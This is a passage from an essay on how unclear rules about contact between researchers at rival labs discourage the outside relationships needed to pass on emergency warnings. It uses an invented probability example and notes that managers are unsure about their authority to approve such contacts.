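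A rule as simple as Achiam's would forbid the Friday call without approval. But it would let researchers meet people from rival labs and discuss published work, so they would know whom to call in an emergency if they got permission. When the rule is unclear, researchers may avoid harmless conversations too, and after a year or two they may not know anyone at the other lab well enough to be believed.

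An unclear rule also creates the most risk for the people with the most contacts. To use invented figures, suppose a researcher's job involves sending 200 messages a year to outside organisations, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of later looking like a breach to the employer. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such message in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For a colleague who sends ten messages, it is about 5 per cent. The people best able to pass on a warning therefore have the most reason to cut back their contacts or move to other work. A clear rule, even a very strict one, could bring the risk close to zero for anyone who follows it.

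An unclear rule does have one advantage over a plain ban, because a researcher who thinks a one-line warning might be allowed may still send it. But researchers are less likely to assume the rule allows it after watching three colleagues lose their jobs.

Managers also have to guess. A manager who isn't sure they have the authority to approve a call to a competitor will probably ask someone more senior, who may not answer until Monday.
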